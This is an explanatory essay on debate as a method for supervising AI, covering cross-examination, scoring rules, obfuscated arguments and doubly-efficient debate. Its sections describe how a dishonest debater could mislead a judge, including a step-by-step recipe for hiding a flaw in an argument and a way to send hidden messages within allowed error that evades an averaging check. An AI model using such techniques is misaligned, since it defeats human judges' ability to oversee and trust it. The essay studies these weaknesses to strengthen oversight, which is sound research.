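In the structured debates, each debater supported an answer with a few short claims. The next round dealt with one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Bob can't win the ice debate this way, because Alice has made no false claim for him to dispute.

Barnes and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier debates without fixed rounds. The dishonest debater often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then filled in the breakdown with true claims. Judges did worse when this debater made the main argument and the honest one could only attack it. Under the new rules, both debaters therefore presented an argument at the same time and then objected to each other's.

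Barnes and Christiano also added a question to every round: given everything said in this round, which answer is better? Bob can now dispute Alice's implication directly and explain that ice takes up more room than the water it melts into. Asking which answer is better also avoids disputes about what counts as true, such as whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false when France has no king.

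The extra question helps only if the debate reaches it. Alice would rather spend the next round on whether part of the ice is above the waterline. If the rules let a randomly chosen debater pick the next topic, she can return to a safe one whenever she is chosen. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater who knows where the mistake is can regain those points by exposing it, while one with no mistake to expose just loses them.

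The judge has to weigh all the claims in a round together to decide which answer is better, which is global verification on a small scale. Barnes and colleagues kept this manageable by limiting an argument to two to four claims and 250 characters.

### A word with two meanings

A short limit makes it harder to say exactly what a word means. In one debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, a debater argued that the water would spill over when the air escaped, because the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) would increase. Whether each of the two subclaims this argument needs is true depends on what "the iceberg" includes.

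| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Its displacement increases | If so, the water spills over |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | False |
| The ice and the air bubble | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both subclaims true. But if Bob disputes the first subclaim, Alice can say she meant the ice alone, and if he disputes the second, she can say she meant the ice and the air. A judge who sees only one branch won't notice the switch.

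Bob could ask Alice what she meant before choosing a branch, but he would have to ask about more than one word. "Displacement" could refer to volume or to the effect of weight, and to water or to air, and the answer to the original question may depend on which she meant. The judge can't solve this by penalising ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

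Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question, such as whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and show the copy's answer to the judge.

By the time Alice has to defend one of her subclaims, she knows which meaning would help her. Her copy comes from when she made the statement, before Bob chose a branch, so it can't tell whether the question is part of a dispute about displacement or about spilling. It has to pick one meaning or answer at random.

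If the copy says the iceberg is the ice alone, Bob disputes the second subclaim. If it says the iceberg includes the air, he disputes the first. He should be able to predict the answer before he chooses a subclaim, because in Barnes's version the two debaters are copies of one model and share its internal activity. If the copy answers at random, Bob can ask more copies the same question and show the judge a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues suggest allowing about ten attempts. If each copy picked either meaning with equal probability, the chance that all ten would agree is 1 in 512.

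Bob may choose which of the ten answers to show the judge, and that choice could also hurt an honest debater. If 2 per cent of an honest debater's answers contained a slip, ten answers would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. Showing the judge all ten would make it easier to tell a slip from a shifting definition.

Before settling on this method, Barnes considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless because an opponent could take the debate in too many directions. A saved copy commits the debater in the same way without anyone writing the claims down.

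Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the human debates, a debater surprised by an answer could instead go back to where the unclear term first appeared and make different choices. Both sides had to act in good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise keep going back forever. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but the debaters were cooperating to make the rule work, so these examples are weak evidence that it stops cheating.

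Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle down. A dishonest debater needs to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is a copy too. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they make different moves, and they can't coordinate in secret, so the other team can predict anything a teammate could. They think this game has no equilibrium for training to settle into, meaning no set of strategies that every player would keep given what the others do.

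### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can solve problems in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so the judge could never read it. NEXP includes all of PSPACE and, most theorists believe, more.

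For example, a short rule can specify which points are linked in a network of 2^100 points. Alice claims that three colours are enough to colour the network so that no two linked points match. She can't write out a colouring of that size, but Bob can ask one copy of her for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of a linked point. If the colours match, Alice loses.

If one copy answered both questions, it could always give the second point a different colour from the first, even if no valid colouring existed. Separate copies have no access to Bob's other questions, so to avoid contradicting each other about the same point, they must all answer from one fixed colouring. If that colouring is faulty, at least one pair of linked points has the same colour, and the judge can see this from just two answers.

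Barnes and colleagues' argument uses a long computation whose memory is too large to describe to the judge, so Alice can describe each midpoint of the halving game only vaguely. In the first round, Bob can still catch her with one question, because the memory contents that follow from the true start must differ in at least one bit from any contents that would lead to her false result. He asks about that bit and disputes the half that doesn't fit her answer. Two rounds later, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be vague, and Bob can't find the error with any feasible number of questions.

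Copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate solve this problem. Bob works out how they would answer about every bit at every step, finds a step where their answers break the rules of the computation, and steers the halving towards that step. The judge can read the few bits involved, and will see that the step is wrong if Alice repeats her copies' answers, or that she contradicts them if she changes a bit.

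Bob has to search an exponentially large object to do this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano later called their hopes for it overly optimistic. They think that with polynomial-time debaters, you can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, *MA*. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough to write out, which a polynomial-time judge can check using random choices.

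### Two claims that are each 90 per cent likely

Even when everyone agrees on what the subclaims mean, debaters may be unsure whether they are true. The probability that each one is true does not determine the probability that all of them are true together.

Suppose your passport is in one of ten drawers, and you have no idea which. Separately, somebody has dropped a ring into one of them at random. Every claim in the table is 90 per cent likely to be true.

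| First claim | Second claim | Chance that both are true |
|---|---|---|
| The passport isn't in drawer 1 | The visa inside the passport isn't in drawer 1 | 90% |
| The passport isn't in drawer 1 | The ring isn't in drawer 1 | 81% |
| The passport isn't in drawer 1 | The passport isn't in drawer 2 | 80% |

The chance that both claims are true can't be higher than 90 per cent, because they can't both be true more often than either one is. It can't be lower than 80 per cent, because each claim is false 10 per cent of the time, so at least one is false no more than 20 per cent of the time. A judge who wanted to be 85 per cent sure should accept the first pair and reject the others, although the separate verdicts are the same in all three cases.

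The range widens as the number of claims increases. If each of n claims has a chance e of being false, the chance that all are true lies between 1 − ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − e. For ten claims that are each 90 per cent likely, it can be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent. It is zero, for example, if your passport is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers and an argument that you have lost it consists of ten claims, each saying that it isn't in a particular drawer. Each claim is 90 per cent likely, but one must be false.

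Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring to deal with probabilities. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. In the 98 per cent of cases where the claim turns out to be true, the more confident answer looks better. If training rewards debaters for how often they win, it teaches them to exaggerate.

A *proper scoring rule* awards points so that debaters expect to score highest by stating the probabilities they believe. Barnes and Christiano's rule measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. With base-2 logarithms, the overconfident debater gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 points, if the claim is true. If it is false, the honest debater gains log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 points. The honest debater leads by an average of 0.12 points per claim, despite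 scoring lower on 98 per cent of claims.

Scoring each claim separately would still miss the dependence between them. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a dishonest argument depends on claims A and B both being true. The honest debater knows that exactly one is false, but not which. If the debater gives each claim a probability of 50 per cent, the judge might think there is a 25 per cent chance that both are true, when they cannot both be true.

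The remedy is to answer each question assuming that the opponent's earlier answers were right. The honest debater now gives A a probability of 50 per cent, and B 0 per cent if A is true. With the ten drawers, the honest answers would start at 90, 89 and 88 per cent, and fall to 50 per cent for the ninth drawer and 0 for the tenth. The separate scores then add up to the score for the answers taken together, because log P(A) + log P(B given A) = log P(A and B). Debaters who maximise their total score therefore have a reason to be accurate about the whole set of answers as well as each one.

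This makes the parts less self-contained. A judge who considers the tenth drawer also has to know the argument's assumptions about the other nine. That is easy with drawers, but in a long argument the judge has to do some of the reading that splitting was supposed to avoid.

### What the whole transcript reveals

A plan can also have a dangerous property that doesn't appear in any single step. Suppose an AI agent asks for 20 permissions to automate a company's accounts. Letting it read the payroll is reasonable, and so is letting it email people outside the company, but with both permissions it could leak everyone's salary. The company could add the subclaim that no two permissions are dangerous together, but checking this would mean checking 190 pairs, and it would miss a danger that needs three permissions.

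Debate has an advantage here because an opponent can point out the dangerous combination. Barnes gave Filan the example of a critic warning the judge that a plan would give the model a lot of power. The judge can treat the warning like any other claim. But the critic has a reason to raise it only if it might change the verdict.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study effects of debate that leave the verdict correct. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. If there is plenty of evidence for the first claim, the debater can choose the pieces that hint at neglect. The bridge is unsafe and every statement may be true, so the opponent has nothing to dispute.

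In a simpler example of theirs, a program searches a list for a marked item. One half of the list contains three-quarters of the marked items, but any marked item is a correct answer. If the program searches at random, the item it returns comes from that half 75 per cent of the time, so the item's location is evidence of which half has more marked items. If the program can choose where to look, it can use that choice to send a message.

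Holland and colleagues prove their main result for debates about long computations with random steps. In each round, Alice estimates the probability that the next bit is 1. Bob can stop the debate and have the judge test an estimate, but the judge must allow for small errors because the estimates come from samples. Alice knows the answer to an unrelated yes-or-no question, and she shifts every estimate slightly up if the answer is yes and slightly down if it is no.

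If the shift is small enough, it barely affects her chance of winning. But the lower bound on how much the transcript reveals about her secret grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until it reaches a fixed share of the secret. For the computations least sensitive to errors in single steps, the shift has to stay below 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, the bound stops growing after roughly 5.8 million rounds. A debater who writes out a whole computation for a single-step challenge could easily produce an exchange that long, and although no person would read it, another AI system could do so later.

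Alice isn't strictly honest here, because she deliberately shifts her estimates within the error that the rules permit. The theorem also measures how much a reader who knew her method could work out, which may be much more than a judge would notice. It therefore shows that debaters could send hidden messages, but not that they could manipulate a judge this way. Choosing which evidence to present about the bridge seems more likely to manipulate a judge.

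As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average while a constant shift remains, so averaging over 10,000 rounds can reveal a shift 100 times smaller than the judge could detect in one round. In their theorem, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60 per cent of the time, while a debater who uses a detectable shift wins less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the judge has to test every round in the run, which uses up some of the effort debate was meant to save.

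The check also tests only for a shift that persists in one direction. Alice could shift her estimates up in odd rounds and down in even rounds for a yes, and do the opposite for a no. Her average error would stay close to zero, but the pattern would reveal just as much.

Barnes suggested to Filan that monitors separate from the judges could look for anything suspicious in a debate, and that the rules could ban certain styles of argument. A monitor might well notice that all the evidence about the bridge seems to point to poor maintenance, but could not spot a shift of 0.04 percentage points by reading.

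## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can locate

Debate saves the judge work because the opponent picks the claim to check, but this helps only if the opponent knows which claim is false. When Alice shifts the meaning of a word or draws a misleading conclusion, Bob can see it. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules so that he could also show the judge. In December 2020, they described a problem that the new rules did not solve, which they called an *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater could often argue for a conclusion that both debaters knew was false, using steps that all looked right, and the honest debater couldn't say which step was wrong.

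### The physics debates

Debaters who knew physics well argued before judges who didn't, on questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano drew some of the dishonest arguments as trees of subquestions. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

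The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and that each step has a small chance of containing it. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate perfectly may take more computation than the debaters have. The new finding was that people could create this situation in ordinary language, which suggests that a dishonest debater may be able to do it on many subjects.

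The evidence for this is thin. Barnes and Christiano give no win rates, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They wrote a number of these arguments, looked them over, and thought a debater could get good at producing them with practice. In a discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that later experiments on supervising AI were too underpowered to detect the problem.

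An obfuscated argument doesn't have to be deliberate. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a pull request that puts all the code for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but whoever wrote it is unlikely to know where they are.

### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct an obfuscated argument on purpose:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
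2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that assuming it would help your case if it were false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer. Then defend each of these points in the same way.

After many repetitions, you are either defending something true or have collected a large number of useful false assumptions.

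An example with a hidden coin shows why the opponent gets stuck. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false claim, F, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, has seen the coin. She makes two subclaims: that the coin shows heads, and that if it shows heads, F is true. The first is false if the coin shows tails, and the second is false if it shows heads. Because Bob knows that F is false, he knows that exactly one subclaim is false, but he can't tell which. A judge would ask what the coin has to do with F, so the recipe requires a subclaim that sounds relevant.

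Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where "if B then A" is false only when B is true and A is false. Let A, B and C be independent claims that are each 50 per cent likely to be true. Alice first argues for A and for "if A then F". She then uses B to defend A, and C to defend "if A then F", which gives her four claims.

| Alice's claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B then A | A is false and B is true |
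| If (if B then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A then F)), then (if A then F) | A is true and C is false |

The right-hand column covers every possibility once, so exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which only one is false.

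Bob can't find the flaw by inspecting Alice's reasoning, because the recipe tells her to pick claims whose truth she doesn't know either. If the debaters are similar models, inspection should stop her from hiding flaws she knows about, and Irving thinks debate needs some guarantee of this kind.

In the same 2025 discussion, Barnes wrote that the recipe may well fail for arbitrary claims. It requires subclaims that the debaters are unsure about even though they know the conclusion is false. Such subclaims may be scarce in a subject the debaters understand thoroughly.

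### Factoring a large number

The difficulty is easier to see in the earlier example about divisors, where a quick test shows that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2^8050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. A computer can find this remainder in about 20 multiplications by repeatedly squaring and keeping only the remainder at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin test, which refines the same idea.

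Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90. Alice therefore makes two subclaims: no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and no number from 46 to 89 does. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that at least one subclaim is false. To find out which, he has to look for a divisor. There are only 88 candidates, so he soon finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

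Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice can again split the candidate divisors in two, at a point where both debaters think each part is equally likely to contain an actual divisor. If Bob could reliably tell which part to dispute, he could repeat this about a thousand times to find a divisor and so factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer.

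Bob therefore has to guess. If each guess has a 50 per cent chance of being right, his chance of still being on the right branch after 20 splits is about one in a million. The debate will almost certainly end with the judge checking some number that Alice says doesn't divide RSA-2048, and finding that she is right.

### What the judge sees

Bob's own argument that RSA-2048 isn't prime consists of the test result and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, but that she doesn't know where. The judge then hears each debater claim that the other's argument has a flaw, without being able to locate it.

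| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its defender says | Each step is very likely to be right | Each step is very likely to be right |
| The opponent says | There is a mistake, but I can't find it | There is a mistake, but I can't find it |
| A step the judge checks is | Always right | Almost always right |

Suppose an argument depends on all N of its steps being right, and exactly one is wrong. If nobody can narrow down the search, checking m steps finds the flaw with probability m/N. With 50 checks of a 1,000-step argument, the probability is 5 per cent. Finding no flaw is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. A judge who began by thinking the honest and obfuscated cases equally likely would be only 51 per cent confident in the argument after 50 checks that found no flaw.

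Choosing the steps more cleverly doesn't help, according to a result by Li and colleagues. For any method that makes at most m checks, counting Bob's as well as the judge's, on a correct argument with N different atomic claims, the chances of checking each claim add up to at most m. At least one claim therefore has a chance of m/N or less of being checked. If that claim were false, the method would behave the same unless it checked that claim, so its chance of accepting the argument would change by at most m/N. Bob can do better only if he knows something about the argument that he didn't learn from these checks.

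Rejecting every argument too large to check would preserve soundness, but the judge would also reject honest arguments of the same size, so an honest debater with a correct answer could lose. Barnes wrote in 2025 that this is why she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes explained to Filan that a draw is as bad as a loss, because debates that always end in draws are useless for training.

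### Would the argument look suspicious?

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, whereas Bob's failure to find a divisor would be little evidence for her argument. The judge could also ban arguments that look like Alice's. But mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so a failure to find mistakes isn't always good evidence that a proof is correct.

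In the physics debates, the honest arguments looked similar to the obfuscated ones. A judge can't reliably spot an obfuscated argument by noticing that nobody would reach a conclusion that way, because an honest debater may also have to defend their answer with an argument they didn't use to reach it. They may have reached it by instinct or with a shortcut that the judge doesn't understand. Length doesn't distinguish the two either. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of honest arguments, each with about 30 nodes and less than half filled in. Another honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached the bottom of only one branch.

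A reader of their post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the debater's reasons for suspecting obfuscation might be hard to defend. An experienced physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but have no better reason to give than having solved many similar problems. A judge who can't evaluate that feeling has no reason to share the suspicion. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something odd about an argument in mechanics, where considering energy is usually simpler than tracking forces, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

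The reply seems right for judges with no experience of the subject. It is weaker for expert judges, who could recognise some of the patterns that the debaters do. But Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that would also work when the debaters knew far more than any judge.

### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Barnes and Christiano hoped that a model's efficient ways of thinking about a problem would let it navigate an exponentially long argument without going through every step. They never expected real debaters to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume.

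Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope. Suppose an argument has 2^100 steps, one of which is wrong. If Bob has no idea where the wrong step is and can check a trillion steps per second, his chance of finding it within a year is about one in 40 billion. His chance is no better if the step is so simple that a child could judge it once somebody pointed it out.

This is why Barnes and Christiano think that polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in MA, which stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and writes a single proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time and can flip coins to help him decide whether to accept the proof. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if it meets two conditions:

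- When the correct answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the correct answer is no, Arthur accepts any proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

MA contains NP. The proof has polynomial length, so Bob can check all of it and Alice cannot hide a flaw. Another reader proposed making both debaters write a full argument at the start, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined running debate in practice, but that it would not extend debate to problems beyond MA.

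This excludes a lot of ordinary expertise. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident in an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and may trust those concepts because of long experience. Translating the argument into steps that anyone can check removes the concepts and makes the argument much longer. Experts may then be unable to find a mistake that they would notice immediately in their own reasoning.

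A model might learn to translate a language without seeing any examples of translation. It may then reach the right answer without having a compact argument that people could check. Barnes credits this example to Christiano.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think that even a very advanced AI is unlikely to exceed the polynomial-time limit. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum version of a standard theoretical computer could efficiently simulate any physical computer. On this view, such an AI probably can't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. When a system such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to do so, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If Lechner and colleagues are right,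 an AI system's advantage will come largely from patterns it has learned, which are hard to defend step by step in a debate.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but it can still go wrong in this way. In the discussion of the 2020 post, Barnes said the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. A tree containing such questions may produce a wrong answer, and you can't always distinguish it from a tree with a good decomposition and a right answer without expanding the whole tree.

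Suppose a well-meaning person wants to know whether a large number is prime. They ask the model whether each of 1,000 ranges contains a divisor. The model can't find divisors of numbers this large, but it has learned that the answer for any one range is nearly always no. It answers no 1,000 times, and the person correctly reasons that if all these answers are right, the number is prime. Training then teaches the model to answer the original question by saying that the number is prime.

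The person made no mistake in splitting the question or combining the answers. The earlier argument for amplification fails at its third premise, that the model copies the amplified system correctly on every subquestion. With enough splits, the subquestions become single divisions that the person can do, so a tree of people could in principle find the divisor. But a model that copied this tree perfectly would have to factor large numbers. A model that always outputs "no" would agree with the tree on almost every range, so training would do little to correct it.

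### Questions that only the debaters can answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses two oracles to model the gap between what debaters know and what a judge can check. H stands for human judgement and D for the debaters' expertise, and both can respond with yes, no or "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some that H can't.

For instance, a strong Go player may see at a glance that a group of stones is lost. A beginner can't, but can check each move in an explanation of how the opponent would capture the group. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that a program which consults only H can work out any of D's answers in this way, though it may take many more steps. Even a polynomial increase could raise the number of steps to the hundredth power, far too many for a debater to write out.

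Recursive debate is supposed to avoid writing them all out. In the simplest case, solving a problem takes t steps that rely on D, and explaining each of these to the judge takes another t steps. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes out the t steps, including D's answers.
2. Bob disputes one of them.
3. Alice explains that step in t smaller steps that a person can judge.
4. Bob disputes one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one question to H.

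Alice writes 2t steps instead of t², so for t = 1,000 she writes 2,000 instead of a million. The difference grows with more levels. At four levels, she writes about 4,000 steps, while a complete explanation would have a trillion.

The method fails when Bob first has to choose which explanation to ask for. Alice can build her argument from questions to which D's answer is "I don't know", and write yes or no anyway. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, neither debater knows which. Each step would be easy to judge once Alice had explained it, but Bob may have to ask for all t explanations, which brings the total back to t² steps.

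It is unclear how often this happens outside cryptography. In the discussion of the post, one commenter points out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims, and that this may often be noticeably hard to do. A reply distinguishes factoring from weaker cases, such as asking for the best holiday destination. Alice may name the best place she has found so far while knowing that more searching might turn up a better one. Bob can often win this kind of debate if he gets more time, whereas in factoring he usually finds nothing even after a long search.

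### Challenging a debater with a planted solution

If Alice is claiming to answer questions that she can't, Bob could ask her a similar question whose answer he already knows. In the factoring example, he multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks her which ranges contain a divisor, which he knows because he chose the primes. If Alice says that every range is empty, he can dispute one that contains a divisor and keep narrowing it until he reaches a divisor that the judge can check.

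Brown-Cohen and Irving call this a *trapdoor* instance. Under their proposed rules, Bob can either dispute a step in Alice's argument as usual or challenge a copy of her with a planted question. If the copy doesn't answer correctly, the debate can continue on the planted question. If the copy answers correctly, Bob has to dispute a step in the original argument.

For this to work, Bob must be able to create questions whose solutions only he knows, and Alice must not be able to tell them from the questions in real debates. If Bob's primes follow a recognisable pattern, for example, Alice's copy can admit ignorance about his numbers while Alice still claims knowledge about the others.

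Some problems don't allow planting. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Suppose a puzzle gives you a number x and asks for a second number, w, such that hashing the two together produces a fixed output, the same for every puzzle. Bob can't make such a puzzle with a known solution, because finding a pair that works is as hard for him as for Alice. If each puzzle can have its own target output, he can easily plant a solution by picking x and w at random, hashing them, and giving Alice x and the result.

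Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered restricting debates to problems where Bob could always plant a solution. He would write down a random candidate and then ask whichever version of the question it satisfied. For example, he might draw a random route between two points on a map, never visiting the same point twice. If the route had at most 10 links, he would ask whether a route of at most 10 links exists. If it had more, he would ask whether there is a route of more than 10 links that never repeats a point. A computer can quickly find the shortest route, but finding the longest route without repeats is NP-hard. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems they can't be expected to solve.

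The remaining objection, raised by a commenter, is that Alice's copy could say "I don't know" to every planted question, even when the problem is factoring. The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the planted questions were demonstrably about as hard as the ones she claims to have answered in the debate. Nobody had found a useful way to formalise that similarity in difficulty, so the protocol remained unproven.

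## Writing the whole argument out: debate with limited debaters

Brown-Cohen and Irving hoped that planted questions would expose a debater who claims knowledge she doesn't have. An earlier protocol avoids such claims more simply, by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses this protocol. The debate is called doubly efficient because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's, whereas the 2018 theorem limited only the judge's.

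### One question, however many steps

The protocol applies the single-step challenge to a computation that follows M, a set of instructions in ordinary language that everyone knows in advance. Some steps follow mechanically from earlier ones. Others need an answer from the human-judgement oracle, and for these Alice writes down the answer she predicts a person would give. Bob carries out the instructions himself to find a step to dispute, and the judge checks that step by asking a person at most one question.

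For a computation of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, while the judge never needs more than one human answer. The extra factor of log T comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript, and is about 20 for a million steps. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, but this doesn't help her, because any transcript that reaches a false conclusion contains a false step.

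Checking contracts is one possible use, since companies and governments have lost millions over misplaced commas. Suppose a contract has 300 clauses, and the instructions are to compare every pair for conflicts. The debaters have to make 44,850 comparisons, but the judge reads only one pair. With 400 clauses, the comparisons rise to 79,800 and the judge still reads one pair. The judge has more to read when a single question is longer, so one question about two long clauses could still take an afternoon.

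During training, the debaters answer the oracle's questions using what they have learned about human judgement, and only the judge's question goes to a real person. After training, Irving and colleagues would let a user take the model's opening answer without a debate. In doubly-efficient debate, the two models still debate each answer, with no people involved, and the user trusts Alice's answer if Bob finds no flaw.

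### Reviewing the evidence on caffeine

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The table lists the plan's instructions and how a judge might settle a dispute about each.

| Instruction | How to check a disputed step |
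|---|---|
| Search for studies on caffeine and learning in college students | Repeat the search |
| Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | Ask a person about the study |
| Keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks | Look up the design in the study |
| Combine the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies | Redo the calculation |
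| Use meta-regression to look for reasons why the results differ | Redo the calculation |

Only the second instruction clearly needs human judgement. In the formal model, however, search results also come from an oracle, because no debater can derive them by reasoning.

Suppose the search finds 400 studies. Alice goes through them one by one, quoting the passages that support each decision. She leaves out one large trial because many students dropped out, and Bob objects. The judge asks a person whether the dropout rate is a clear flaw, and the answer decides the debate without any person having to assess the other 399 studies.

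This rule is harsh on an honest debater who makes mistakes. If Alice predicts human answers correctly 99 per cent of the time, she has a 2 per cent chance of getting all 400 right. Any mistake Bob finds loses her the debate, even if it doesn't affect the conclusion. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters can simulate human judgement very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

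### When Alice has to find the plan

The judge in this example checks whether Alice followed the plan, not whether it was a good one. A researcher might instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning and leave the plan to Alice, who then writes it, justifies each part, and carries it out. The instructions M become "check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan".

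Bob can now dispute the justification too. If Alice says that six weeks is long enough to measure an effect on learning, he can challenge her, and the judge considers only that claim. The protocol is otherwise the same, and the judge's work doesn't increase.

Complexity theorists call the plan a *witness*, something that makes a true claim easier to verify, like a proposed solution to an NP problem. With a witness, doubly-efficient debate covers problems whose solutions people could verify if they had time to check every step. When human answers are partly random, these problems form a version of MA, the class that Barnes and Christiano considered the limit for polynomial-time debaters.

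The theorem assumes that Alice already has the witness, so the bound on the debaters' work doesn't include finding it. To show that a huge number has a divisor in some range, for example, she only needs to name one, but finding it may be infeasible. If she can't find one, she loses the debate even though her claim is true.

### Judges who don't always agree

People may disagree about whether a dropout rate is a clear flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* has a second protocol for such cases, in which the oracle may answer the same question differently each time. Alice now predicts a probability, such as a 75 per cent chance that a person would call the study flawed.

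The review can't continue until the study is either included or excluded, so the debaters draw an answer with that probability. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the total is 1.33, which becomes 0.33. This is below 0.75, so Alice records the study as flawed and leaves it out. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's. The result is truly random if at least one of the numbers is, so one honest debater is enough to make the draw fair.

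Bob can object to Alice's probability. If he does, the judge asks many people whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 per cent. If Bob never objects, the result at the end of Alice's transcript stands.

The honest debater wins at least 60 per cent of the time under this protocol. For comparison, the computation itself only has to give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise the 60 per cent to about 98 per cent. The researchers also verified a slightly different version of the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

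### When small errors add up

Alice could make a small error in every probability without any single error being large enough for Bob to win. Over T steps, errors of about 1/T each can add up to a large change in the outcome. The theorem therefore needs the computation to satisfy a *Lipschitz condition*. If no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final outcome must change by less than K times that amount.

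Suppose a conclusion requires a majority of 1,001 studies to be sound, and people would call each one sound with a probability of 80 per cent. Those probabilities would have to fall to around 50 per cent before the outcome was in doubt, so K is about 3. Now suppose the conclusion requires all of 1,000 studies to be sound, and people would call each one sound with a probability of 99.99 per cent. They would call all 1,000 sound about 90 per cent of the time. If each probability fell to 99.9 per cent, they would do so only 37 per cent of the time, so K must be nearly 600.

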